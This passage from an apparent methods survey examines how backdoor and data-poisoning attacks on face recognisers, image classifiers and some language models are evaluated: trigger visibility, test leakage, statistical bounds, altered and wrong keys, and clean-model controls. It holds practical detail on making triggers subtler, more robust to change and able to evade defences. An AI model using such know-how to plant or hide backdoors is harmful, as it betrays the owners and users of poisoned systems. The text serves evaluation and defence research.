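Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, did test people, including on Chen's blend over the whole image. People took 1.4% of the blended images for clean and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the clean ones. They missed Nguyen and Tran's own key, a slight warping of the picture, 38.6% of the time. Someone guessing would miss half, so even the warping was somewhat noticeable.

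This is evidence against the claim that blended keys are hard to notice, but it doesn't show whether people would notice faint glasses, which change a smaller part of the image. Whether people notice a key also depends heavily on its strength. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) tested whether 25 participants could find keys in recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. At the lowest strength, 4% found the key, and at ten times that strength, 96% did. A paper that claims a key is invisible should therefore report the blend ratio.

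It also needs the score that guessing would give. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had been told what backdoor keys typically look like did no better than chance at picking the one poisoned image out of five. Someone guessing on that test would be fooled 80% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no test like Nguyen and Tran's, so the two fooling rates can't be compared directly.

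For a key that looks like a legitimate input, what matters is whether people suspect it, since anyone can see an object such as a pair of sunglasses. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes a sensible test for this. Its key is an ordinary object, such as a harness, edited into a photograph. Forty people saw ten such photographs mixed with ten real photographs of a harness and had to say which were poisoned. If the real photographs had contained no harness, people could have identified the poisoned ones by the harness alone, without finding anything wrong with it.

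This kind of test would be useful for checking Dao and colleagues' ratings, which are debatable. They rate a fake beard as natural-looking and sunglasses as not, and many security guards would probably disagree.

For text keys, human judgments and automated scores can differ widely. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) measured the share of poisoned film reviews that people missed when looking for them. It also scored the reviews with ParaScore, an automated measure of paraphrase quality.

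| Key | Attack success | Escaped human readers | ParaScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase "I watch this 3D movie" | 95.7% | 22.1% | 0.939 |
| Fixed sentence structure | 80.6% | 37.9% | 0.911 |
| Style of a tweet, with hashtags | 88.2% | 54.3% | 0.884 |
| Informal language and slang only | 97.3% | 64.3% | 0.906 |

The inserted phrase has the best ParaScore, although people caught it most often. It makes the text ungrammatical but leaves the rest of the review unchanged, so the text stays close to the original. The key that people missed most often also had the highest attack success, so choosing a subtler key doesn't always make the attack less effective.

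Image-quality scores can fail in the same way. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023) measured two common ones and found that an obvious patch scored better on average than subtler keys, because it leaves most of the picture unchanged. Dao and colleagues use one of these scores to argue that their noise has become less visible. The score is reasonable for comparing two versions of the same kind of noise, but not for comparing noise with a sticker.

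How easily people notice a key also depends on the text around it. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students tried to pick the backdoored text out of five by how natural it sounded. They succeeded up to 97.1% of the time when the key was a whole sentence that didn't fit the subject or style of the surrounding text. Rewording the sentence to fit made it harder to find. When the key was a topic rather than a sentence, the students did worse than chance.

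All these tests probably overstate how often annotators would notice a key in practice, because the participants were looking for something wrong, unlike a tired annotator who has already labeled thousands of photographs.

### What to report

A reader needs four things to interpret a success rate:

- **The number of keys.** Two hundred test photographs of one pair of sunglasses are still one key.
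- **The selection rule**, including the pool the keys came from and whether the evaluator chose them before or after seeing any results.
- **Every key's result**, with the injection formula and blend ratio, and not just the average or the best.
- **The discarded keys**, with the reason for dropping each one and any results obtained.

Discarded keys are easy to leave out of a report, even though evaluators rarely have a reason to hide them. Utomo and colleagues tried three versions of a selection rule and put only one in their main tables, because it gave the strongest and most consistent results. They say this, so readers know to treat its results as a best case. Including the other two results would have shown how much the choice helped.

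Dropping keys can change the reported result even when the reason is innocent. Suppose the evaluator of the door camera draws 12 pairs of sunglasses at random from a shop's catalogue, then drops two because they are so large that the software no longer finds a face. Of the other ten, eight give more than 80% success. "Eight out of ten" is correct for the keys that were tested, but an attacker who bought a random pair from that shop would have had an eight in twelve chance of getting one that worked that well.

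## Keep the test inputs separate from the poisoning samples

After choosing the keys, the evaluator must choose inputs to test them on. Success on a near-copy of a poisoning sample may only show that the network memorised that sample. Machine-learning researchers normally guard against this by testing on data held out from training. Backdoor evaluators have more to check, because a test input can overlap with the clean training images, the images the attacker used, or the key.

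### The three-way split

Chen and colleagues took their photographs from YouTube Aligned Face, a collection of cropped and aligned video frames. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images and divided the remaining images into three non-overlapping sets. They used one set to train the model, one for testing, and one to supply the poisoning samples, representing the attacker's own photographs.

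How much this separation matters depends on the attack. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who trains substitute models and uses them to compute poison for a victim's model. The attack worked more than 40% of the time when the substitutes and the victim's model were trained on the same images, but only 20–25% when their training images didn't overlap. Chen's attacker computes nothing from training data, so seeing the victim's images would probably have helped much less.

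Chen and colleagues describe a split by image but no attempt to separate people or videos, so the attacker's set can show the same people as the training set, even in the same clip.

### One photograph as the key

In the simplest experiment, the key was a single random face photograph and the target label was a random wrong name. To make the five poisoning samples, Chen and colleagues shifted every colour value in the photograph by a random amount between −5 and +5. They trained DeepID on data that included these samples, then tested it on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies.

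In all ten runs, the backdoored model labeled every test image with the target's name, with a confidence of almost 1. Clean accuracy stayed close to the clean model's 97.83%.

The new copies differ from the poisoning samples in nearly every pixel, but only slightly. Two such copies differ by an average of about 3.3 per colour value, or 1.3% of the scale. The original photograph is an even easier test, because it is closer to each poisoning sample than the samples are to one another. Chen and colleagues attribute the 100% result to the poison and the test copies coming from the same distribution.

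The experiment does show that a network can learn five mislabelled pictures among 600,000. Repetition probably helps. Training drew 90 images per person in each of 450 passes, so if the target had the average number of images, each poisoning sample would have appeared about 85 times.

Chen and colleagues describe the goal as getting the model to mistake one person's *photos* for another person's, but they tested each backdoor only on copies of one photo. A new photo changes the pose, light and expression, which alters the colour values by far more than 5. The test therefore doesn't show that the attacker can walk up to a camera and pass as the target.

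Results from other attacks suggest that this separation could matter a lot. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-tested two attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen photograph without adding a trigger to it. Flipping that photograph left to right cut the success rate from 92% to 7% for one attack and from 88% to 40% for the other. Both attacks use correctly labelled poison and tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, so the figures don't carry over to faces.

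Aghakhani and colleagues tested their attack on new views of the same object, using photographs of cars on a turntable. Poison computed from five views of a car worked on about 50% of the unseen angles, over 16 percentage points more than poison computed from one view with the same number of poisoning samples. An evaluator who claims that a person's face works as a key therefore needs several photographs of that person, some for the poison and others for the test. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) comes closer to this, since its attacker may try three different images of the same face.

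Chen and colleagues also took 50 camera photographs of five friends and used each one as a separate key, again with 100% success. This did not test whether a single key still works across new photographs.

### Frames from the same video

Many of the collection's 600,000 images are not independent, because they are frames from the same video. Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces*, the page for the underlying dataset, gives a rate of 24 frames per second and lists 591 of the 1,595 people as having only one video. Chen and colleagues removed 312 people who had too few images. Even if all 312 had only one video, at least 279 of the remaining 1,283 people (22%) did too, so their training and test images must come from the same clip.

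The others may have the same problem. If the frames were split at random, nearly every test frame has an adjacent frame, 1/24 of a second away, in one of the other two sets.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) shows that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes the same risk for consecutive frames of driving video. It also cites a medical study in which carelessly splitting MRI slices inflated test accuracy by 40–55% on smaller datasets.

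*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of hardware photographs, sorts near-duplicates into groups and measures overlap by the leakage rate, the share of test images that have another image from their group in the training set. A random split of its images gives a leakage rate of 75%, and a split by group gives zero. If each video clip counts as a group, the leakage rate in Chen's test set is at least 22% and could be close to 100%.

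The right fix depends on the task. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), which checks 128 time-series datasets, distinguishes models that have to recognise a *class* in unfamiliar subjects, which need new subjects in the test, from models that have to re-identify *known* subjects, which need new recordings of them. The door camera belongs to the second group. Tel Aviv University's benchmark keeps all of a person's videos in one split, which suits its task of deciding whether two videos show the same person. That split wouldn't work for a model that outputs names, because it can't name someone missing from its training data. Chen and colleagues could have used the 1,004 people with at least two videos and kept one video of each person for testing.

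The overlap makes 97.83% a less reliable estimate of how well the system would recognise people on another day. The comparison between poisoned and clean models is more reliable because both were tested on the same easy images, although an easy test can hide damage that harder images would reveal. Results from the master-key study are somewhat reassuring on this point. Its models were trained on still photographs and tested on frames from this video collection, where the clean model reached only 85.9% and the three poisoned models scored between 85.66% and 85.92%.

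The overlap may even have made the single-photo attack harder. Chen and colleagues drew each key from the same collection, so the training set probably contained neighbouring frames of that person under the correct name. The model had to learn the wrong name for one frame and the right name for nearly identical ones. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) avoids this by taking its key faces from outside the dataset. For the door camera, a key from inside the dataset represents an employee the system already knows, and one from outside represents a stranger.

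Later work on these faces used a similar protocol. *Just Rotate it* (2022) used 100 people, with 100 training images, 10 test images and 10 backdoor images of each, and reached 100% clean accuracy. Each person's 120 images could come from five seconds of video at 24 frames per second, which might help explain the accuracy. But the task was also easier, because there were only 100 people and the networks were pretrained on other faces.

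### Two smaller overlaps

Chen and colleagues tested the cartoon and random noise patterns by blending each one into every image of the "entire benign dataset". If that means all 600,000 images, the test included training images and the images the attacker had used to make poisoning samples.

Neither overlap changes the results much. At most 1,154 of the test images (0.2%) had been used as poison. Frames from the same clips as the poison are a bigger concern. With 115 poisoning samples, these frames would make up only a few percent of the test, so they can't explain the noise pattern's 97% success rate. With 1,154 samples, they could make up around a third, so those results deserve more caution. The clean training images in the test probably made the attack succeed less often, since the model had already learned their correct labels.

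Chen and colleagues also used the test set to choose the model. They trained DeepID for 450 passes through the data and kept the version with the best test accuracy, so the reported clean accuracy is the best of many scores on the same 12,830 images. Chance alone moves a score on that many images by about 0.13 percentage points, so picking the best probably added a few tenths of a point at most. Most of the differences between the clean model and the poisoned ones are no larger than that, so we can't tell from them whether poisoning slightly harmed accuracy. The clearest exception is the model trained with 1,154 poisoning samples that had the cartoon blended in at a ratio of 0.02. It scored 95.59%, which is 2.2 percentage points below the clean model and too large a gap to result from picking the best score.

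The attack success rates are more reliable because Chen and colleagues chose the model version by its clean accuracy, not by how well the backdoor worked. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing the model on a separate validation set, as *E-Waste-Bench* does.

### Count keys, not images

All 21 test images succeeded in each of the ten runs, giving 210 successes, but these were not independent trials. The 21 images in a run share one key, one target and one trained model, so they succeed or fail largely together. If the trials had been independent, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the attack works at least 98.6% of the time. A claim about how many photographs would work as keys rests on only ten trials.

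Suppose a share p of all photographs in the collection make working keys. The chance that ten random ones all work is p¹⁰. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that at least 74% of such photographs would work, for this network and this collection.

| Random keys tested, all successful | 95% lower bound on the share that work |
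|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single failure in ten would lower the bound from 74% to 61%.

The 50 camera photographs show only five people, so the bound is 55%, as for five trials, rather than the 94% that 50 independent keys would give. The five people were also friends of the researchers rather than a random sample.

The usual formula for a standard error, √(p(1−p)/N), fails here because it gives zero whenever every trial succeeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead set p to one half when there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. For ten successes in ten trials, this gives a standard error of 16 percentage points.

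*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) sensibly counts each key as one trial, even though it tests the key on 1,000 images. Each of its 20 trials uses a new random key, target class, set of poisoned images and network initialisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most of their tests. They criticise earlier papers for using few trials and for always attacking the same pair of classes. When they used one such fixed pair themselves, the success rate of one attack fell from 92% to 80%. Chen and colleagues avoided the fixed-pair problem by drawing the target at random each time.

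Ten trials remained common, as in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), partly because each trial requires training another model. Language models take far more compute to train. Hu and colleagues trained most of their poisoned models three times from different random starting points, but they used only one rare string and one family of file paths. Their repeats therefore measure how much results vary between training runs, not whether a different word in the path would have worked as well.

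### A ladder of hold-outs

The table lists what an evaluator can hold out, from the easiest test to the hardest. A *carrier* is the ordinary input that the attacker adds the key to.

| What is new in the test | What high success supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only random noise on the poisoned photograph | The model learned the key and tolerates slight noise | Single-photo keys of Chen and colleagues |
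| The carrier | The key works on inputs the attacker didn't use | A cartoon blended into other photographs |
| The person or setting | The key works for new wearers or in new places | Glasses on someone who appears in no poisoning sample |
| The key's appearance | The key survives changes in angle, size or light | Unseen car angles of Aghakhani and colleagues |
| The key, within a family | The model learned what the family has in common | File paths that appear in no poisoned document |

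A single-photo key has no carrier, so the second and third rows don't apply to it. The next test after noisy copies uses a new photograph of the same person, which changes the key's appearance.

Each test is more informative when paired with an easier one that differs in a single respect. Hu and colleagues did this with file paths, and found 92.0% success on unseen paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoning samples. With only the first figure, a reader couldn't tell whether the 8% of failures came from the new paths or from a backdoor that sometimes fails even on paths it was trained on.

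Their test prompts also covered different topics from the poisoned documents, so the setting was new too. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the documents and the prompts, so some habits of phrasing may appear in both. Prompts from real users would be a harder test.

The word "unseen" also needs a definition. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, warn that success with the exact training key may reflect memorisation, and their own success rate on unseen image keys ranged from 10% to 97% depending on how they generated the keys. The model may also have learned a narrower family of triggers than the evaluator assumes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) hypothesised that a backdoor keyed to one citation of a technical standard would respond to any citation of that form, but the results suggested a narrower trigger.

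For the door camera, the evaluator could film the staff on five days, train on the first three, choose the model on the fourth and test on the fifth. The poisoning samples would come from a different camera and show people who don't take part in the test. Other volunteers would wear the sunglasses on the fifth day. To claim that most sunglasses in a shop would work, the evaluator would have to repeat the poisoning and training for each of many randomly chosen pairs, and 59 successes in a row would be enough to conclude that more than 95% of the shop's sunglasses work.

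## Test altered versions of the key

A key rarely reaches the model looking exactly as it did in the poisoning samples. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* that software resizes, denoises or compresses pictures before the model receives them, and that a real object looks different as the light, distance and camera angle change. The attacker may also change the key on purpose.

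A test with the identical key misses all of this. It also can't distinguish a model that has memorised a few exact colour values in one place from one that has learned what the sunglasses look like, because both would score 100%.

### Faint in training, strong in use

Chen and colleagues deliberately varied the key's strength. In most tests, they made it fainter in the poisoning samples than in the inputs used to trigger the backdoor. The table shows half of their results for DeepID.

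| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Poisoning samples | Success at 0.1 in use | at 0.2 | at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 577 | 27.96% | 85.92% | 99.87% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | not given |
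| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | not given |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 115 | 24.20% | 75.44% | not given |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 577 | 83.69% | 99.61% | not given |

For the noise pattern with a training ratio of 0.2 and 115 samples, an evaluator who tested only at the training ratio would report a backdoor that works about half the time. In the same model, the backdoor works 97% of the time at a ratio of 0.5 and almost never at 0.1.

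The mismatch helps the attacker because a data reviewer can study a poisoning sample for as long as they like, while nobody may ever look at the picture from an unattended camera. Using a stronger key in the attack also reduces the number of poisoning samples needed. With 115 samples, a key at 0.5 had a higher success rate than the 93.15% that a key at 0.2 reached with ten times as many.

For a given test strength, training at the same strength isn't always best. With 577 samples and a test ratio of 0.2, training with noise at 0.1 did better than training with it at 0.2 (86% against 75%). With 115 samples, 0.2 did better. Fainter poison seems to need more samples but then works with a weaker key. However, the table has one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so a difference of ten points could be partly luck.

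Some of the failures behind the low figures may be images that the model did assign to the target, but with confidence below the 0.85 threshold. Chen and colleagues also tested the cartoon only at strengths at least twice that used in the poison, so the table doesn't show how well it would work if something weakened it before it reached the model.

### Fixed keys can be fragile

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that small changes could make a key useless. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They added the key, a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels, to a quarter of the training images, always in the same corner.

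The unaltered key worked every time, but when Li and colleagues moved the square by two or three pixels, the success rate fell below 50%. Making the grey darker also reduced the success rate sharply, while making it lighter did not, which fits Chen's results on strength.

Changing the whole picture was just as effective. With a black and white version of the square, flipping the picture left to right cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 1%. Shrinking the picture by four pixels and randomly padding it back to size cut the rate to under 2%. Another attack still succeeded 95.7% of the time after the flip because its key was symmetrical.

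As a remedy, Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned pictures before training. The square then worked 100% of the time under every change they tested. The symmetrical key gained less, and on one network its success on unaltered pictures fell from 95.6% to 86.0%, which they attribute partly to the smaller number of images poisoned with it.

The fragility may be exaggerated for an attacker who only contributes data. Developers often crop training pictures at random so that the model learns to ignore small shifts. Li and colleagues did this, but they added the square after cropping, so its position never varied during training. If this attacker poisons the data first and the victim crops it later, the key shifts with the rest of the picture, and the victim unknowingly applies part of the remedy for the fragility.

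When Li and colleagues tested the remedy, they transformed the clean training pictures in the same way as the poisoned ones. Padding leaves black edges around a picture, and if only poisoned pictures had them, the edges themselves could become a key. An evaluator who varies the poison needs this control, although an attacker who can only add samples cannot change the clean ones.

### Both directions on one grid

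Lin and colleagues tested strength more systematically. For each of seven attacks on four image collections, they trained a separate model at each key strength and then tested every model at every strength. One of the attacks blends in a Hello Kitty picture, as Chen and colleagues did. These are some of its success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Blend ratio in training | 0.1 in use | 0.2 in use | 0.3 in use |
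|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82.24% | 94.12% | 88.54% |
| 0.1 | 89.85% | 99.80% | 99.98% |
| 0.3 | 10.19% | 56.20% | 99.89% |

A success rate near 10% means that the attack failed. A model trained on a key at strength 0.1 responds to the same key at 0.3, but a model trained at 0.3 does not respond to it at 0.1. An evaluator who tested each model only at its training strength would see success rates of 90% and nearly 100% and conclude that the stronger training key was better.

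To explain the asymmetry, Lin and colleagues looked for the network units involved in the backdoor. A stronger key at test time moved these units' activity further from its level on clean images, but after training with a stronger key, the same test key shifted their activity less. It's as if the model learns a threshold, and training with a faint key sets it low enough for a strong test key to exceed easily.

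This explanation works for opacity but not for every change that makes a key more visible. On face photographs, a patch showing a cartoon bomb worked 99.79% of the time when it was 8 pixels wide in both training and use. When it was enlarged to 24 pixels in use only, it worked 34.11% of the time, not far above the roughly 28% that failed attacks scored on that collection. According to Lin and colleagues, patches of very different sizes hardly overlap, so the larger one doesn't contain the details the model learned. The success rate of a key that warps the picture fluctuated as the warping increased, but rose overall.

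An average over strengths can hide a strength at which the attack mostly fails. With a square patch on CIFAR-10, the best attack trained at a single opacity averaged 84.67% success over the test opacities but only 10.61% at the worst one. When half of the poisoned images carried the square at opacity 0.7 and half at 0.1, the worst case rose to 92.77% and the average to 99.08%. (The paper's abstract gives the 92.77% for a mix of 1.0 and 0.1, but its results table gives 66.98% for that mix.) An attacker who expects the key to vary can therefore prepare for it, and an evaluation that assumes a single fixed strength would underestimate that attacker.

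### Testing a family that excludes the trained key

Strength and position are changes to one recognisable key. Feng and colleagues went further and asked whether a backdoor planted with one key responds to a whole family of other keys. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Poison the training data with a single key.
2. Build a family of variants that excludes that key.
3. Measure success with the trained key and with the family, using only test images whose true label isn't the target.

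The difference is the trigger generalization gap:

gap = max(0, success with the trained key − average success over the family).

If the trained key works 95% of the time and the variants average 80%, the gap is 15 percentage points. If the variants do better than the trained key, the gap is recorded as zero.

A small gap between the success rates for the trained key and its variants means little unless both rates are given. A backdoor that works 20% of the time with the trained key and 18% with its variants has a gap of only 2 points, and one that never works has a gap of zero.

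Feng and colleagues ran the protocol on five image collections, five network designs and three poisoning rates. The largest gap in the 75 combinations was 5.4 points. Because they had chosen the variants to work, they also ran a stress test with variants chosen in other ways, using CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Keys in the test | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The trained key | 99.5% | |
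| Variants aligned with the trained key inside a substitute network | 97.1% ± 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Random variants, screened for alignment | 93.5% ± 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Evenly spread variants in the same subspace | 91.4% ± 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Random variants in the same subspace | 75.0% ± 9.9 | 24.5 |
| Variants outside the subspace | 10.1% ± 0.1 | 89.4 |

A list of settings defines each pattern. Variants in the same subspace differ from the trained key only in a limited set of directions and by a limited amount. "Aligned" means the variant produces a similar response inside the network. Feng and colleagues judged this on a substitute network because their attacker can't see the victim's.

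The 97.1% applies to an attacker who selects good variants in advance. The 75.0% is closer to what happens when the key changes by accident, but it's not an estimate for tilted sunglasses, because these keys are faint digital patterns.

The 10.1% is higher than expected if the model ignored the key. Such a model would usually give the right label, and Feng and colleagues' definition excludes images for which the target *is* the right label. Li and colleagues use the same exclusion on the same collection, and their failed attacks scored about 1%. Either the variants outside the subspace made the model's answers nearly random, which would pick the target about 10% of the time among ten classes, or the test included images of the target class after all. If it did, the other rates are also slightly too high, and 75.0% would become about 72%. Testing a clean model on the same images would help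 to settle which explanation is right.

### Why similar pixels are a poor guide

An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and scores each label from that list alone. Two keys that lead to similar representations can therefore have the same effect even if they look quite different, and keys that look alike can still have different effects.

Feng and colleagues turn this into a condition. Pictures with the trained key form a cluster of representations. At its centre, the target's score leads the next label's by some margin γ. Suppose that no score changes by more than L for each unit of distance. Moving one unit can then lower the target's score by L and raise a rival's by L, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L. Now take a variant whose own cluster has its centre a distance *a* away, with most of its pictures within a radius *r* of that centre.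 Those pictures are certain to get the target label if

2L(a + r) < γ.

With γ = 6 and L = 1, the condition, which does not refer to pixels, limits a + r to 3. A variant with a = 1 and r = 1.5 totals 2.5, which is within the limit. If r covers 95% of its pictures, the variant succeeds at least 95% of the time. If a is 2 instead, the total is 3.5 and the guarantee no longer applies, though the variant may still work.

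The condition explains success but doesn't predict it, because Feng and colleagues use L to describe the geometry and don't measure it for the whole network. Their stress test supports this explanation, since screening random variants for alignment raised success from 75.0% to 93.5%. The evenly spread variants reached 91.4%, but that result is harder to interpret because the results table describes them only as "bounded sampling". If nobody screened them for alignment, staying close to the trained key's settings may account for much of the effect.

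The earlier experiments also show that pixel differences can be a poor guide to how well an altered key will work. Li and colleagues moved their square by three pixels, which changed at most 18 of the 1,024 pixels, yet the attack's success fell by more than half. When Chen and colleagues raised the ratio of their noise from 0.2 to 0.5, nearly every pixel changed, some colour values by more than 70, and the attack worked better.

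In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues compare a backdoor to a hash function, which maps many inputs to the same output. Cryptographers design hash functions to make such collisions hard to find, but nobody designs backdoors that way. After defences had reduced the original key's success rate to chance, other patterns still triggered the target label more than 90% of the time. However, these patterns were computed to fool the model, and such patterns can fool clean models too, so Abad and colleagues also check whether they shift the representation in the same direction as the original key.

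Text keys show the same effect. A model in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* had learned to respond to a citation of one RFC, a numbered internet standard. It responded to citations of other RFCs 96% of the time, but to identically laid out citations of other standards only 17% of the time. A different base model, trained with the same key, responded to almost anything that began with the word "per".

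### Choosing the range and reporting the spread

The evaluator should base the range of alterations on the system under test. For the door camera, they could film employees who already wear glasses and measure how much the position, size and brightness of the glasses vary in the pictures the model receives. This requires no backdoor, so the evaluator can set the range before seeing any attack results. If the software aligns every face before recognition, the position of the glasses will vary little, and a test with large shifts would make the attack look weaker than it is.

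It's worth testing somewhat beyond that range, until the attack fails, to find out how much the key can vary and still work. Size, position and colour, which Abad and colleagues varied in their square patches, are sensible properties to start with. Changing one at a time shows which of them matters. Several vary at once in real photographs, so the evaluator also needs to test some combinations.

As with the choice of key, the right summary figure depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker sets the strength of the alteration, the right figure is the highest success rate across strengths. Brightness at the door depends on the weather, which the attacker can't control, so the evaluator needs an average weighted by how often each brightness level occurs. Lin and colleagues weight every strength equally in their averages, which is fine for comparing attacks but doesn't predict how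 often an attack would succeed on a particular camera.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance which objects count as altered versions of the key. Near-identical sunglasses from another manufacturer could count as an altered key or as a wrong one. An evaluator who decides after seeing the results could count a success as evidence of robustness to alterations, or a failure as evidence of secrecy, since a wrong key should not work.

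Finally, the report should show how much the results vary between versions, as well as the average. Suppose the evaluator tests ten altered versions of the sunglasses on two poisoned models. The first model gives the target's name 75% of the time for every version. The second does so 99% of the time for seven versions and 19% of the time for the other three. Both average 75%, and if the trained key works equally well on both, they also have the same gap between the trained key and the altered versions. But the standard deviation between versions is zero for the first model and about 37 points for the second. An attacker who knows which seven versions work can trigger the second model's backdoor almost every time. The report should therefore give the rate for the trained key, the number of altered versions, and the average, minimum and standard deviation of their rates, preferably with the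 result for each version. It should give the variation between training runs separately.

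## Test wrong keys and clean models

Altered versions of the key should still work, but other objects should not. *BELT* (2023) calls this property exclusivity. Without it, a colleague's own sunglasses could expose the door camera's backdoor. Chen and colleagues also want to stop rival attackers from using the same backdoor.

A loose key also makes the backdoor easier to detect. Many defences search a suspect model for any pattern that sends most inputs to one label, so they don't need to recover the attacker's exact key. *BELT* calls the other patterns that activate the backdoor "fuzzy triggers". When the researchers used four known attacks but trained the models to ignore fuzzy triggers, the backdoored models got past seven defences.

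### What a wrong-key rate of 0% can show

Chen and colleagues tried wrong keys for every version of their attack. They used a different photograph when the true key was one photograph, and other reading glasses and sunglasses when it was a pair of glasses. The wrong-key rate was 0% in every test, on both networks and with real glasses, even without the 0.85 confidence threshold that they applied to true keys.

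The test with photographs is easy to pass because a wrong key is an ordinary picture of someone else, and clean accuracy already measures most of how the model handles those. The clean model misnames about 278 of the 12,830 test photographs. If those errors were spread evenly over the 1,283 names, each name would be wrongly given to about 0.2 photographs. Another photograph of the person in the real key would be a harder wrong key.

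The other glasses are a more useful test, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many pairs they tried. They show two examples, one pair of reading glasses and one of sunglasses.

The number matters because a few failures prove little. If n randomly chosen pairs all fail, the same reasoning as for the single-photo keys gives a 95% upper bound on q, the share of other glasses that would open the backdoor:

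q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 50 pairs, this gives about 5.8%, so an evaluator who sees no successes with 50 independent wrong keys can rule out a true rate above about 6%, but not a rate of 5%. In a company where 100 people wear their own glasses, a 5% rate would mean that about five people's glasses open the backdoor. With only two pairs, the bound is 78%. The bound is valid only if the evaluator drew the pairs at random from a defined pool, such as the glasses that employees wear.

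Here too, many photographs of one pair count as one key. In the door camera's wrong-key test, nine of the 300 photographs succeeded. Suppose the 300 photographs show 30 pairs, ten times each. If the nine successes come from nine different pairs, each of those pairs works one time in ten, but if they all come from one pair, that pair works nine times in ten and its owner has a key to the building. The report should give each pair's success rate, or at least the highest one, and the evaluator should decide before the test what rate makes a pair count as working.

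### Compare a poisoned and a clean model, with and without the key

The evaluator needs four measurements to show that the true key works because of poisoning. Even a perfect wrong-key test can't show this. The table extends the door camera example with photographs of the same 200 people, taken in the same session without the sunglasses. Each cell gives the share of photographs identified as the target employee.

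| | Sunglasses on | Sunglasses off |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 92% (184/200) | 1% (2/200) |
| Clean model | 12% (24/200) | 0.5% (1/200) |

A high rate in the top right would mean that the poisoned model identifies too many people as the target, with or without the key. A high rate in the bottom left would mean that the sunglasses themselves make people look like the target. Putting on the sunglasses raises the rate by 91 points on the poisoned model and 11.5 points on the clean one, so poisoning accounts for 79.5 of the 91 points.

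The bottom left cell is usually uninteresting for an artificial key. Abad and colleagues applied their keys to clean image classifiers and got success rates of about 10% with 10 classes, 1% with 100 and 0.5% with 200, the same as guessing.

A natural key's success rate on a clean model can vary widely with the data and the model's design. The writing-style attack that Shen and colleagues re-examined looks even weaker on hate speech than on film reviews. When they rewrote the hate-speech test texts as poetry, the poisoned model gave the target label 90.04% of the time and a clean model 88.55%. Another attack uses a particular sentence structure as its key. On film reviews, this key succeeded on 48% of texts with a clean LSTM, an older type of language network, and on 25% with a clean BERT, a more recent one. On offensive posts, it succeeded on only 4% with a clean BERT. The clean model in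 the comparison therefore needs the same design and the same clean data as the poisoned one.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting an attack's strength as the difference between its success rates on the poisoned and clean models. This is good practice, but the clean model's rate limits how large the difference can be. If the clean model already gives the target label 88.55% of the time, poisoning can add at most 11.45 points, however well the backdoor works. Evaluators should therefore report both rates. Better still, they can run the same inputs through both models and count those that the clean model labels correctly and the poisoned model assigns to the target label.

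Chen and colleagues don't report the success rate of their glasses on a clean model in their main text. This probably matters little for their own results because they chose the target names at random. A clean model would give a randomly chosen name to no more than about 1/1,283 (0.08%) of people in sunglasses on average, whichever names it favors for them.

An attacker who picks the target deliberately could choose an employee who wears dark glasses in most of the training photographs. Even a clean model might then quite often mistake other people in dark glasses for that employee. The attacker benefits whether the door opens because of the backdoor or because of this weakness, but the company needs to know which, because removing the poisoning samples would leave the weakness in place.

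Wrong keys also need to be tested on a clean model. In the door camera example, the clean model identified 5 of the 300 people in different glasses as the target, while the poisoned model identified 9. More than half of the poisoned model's wrong-key rate may therefore be unrelated to the backdoor.

### Search for other keys that work

Later researchers stopped picking wrong keys and started computing them, with much higher success rates.

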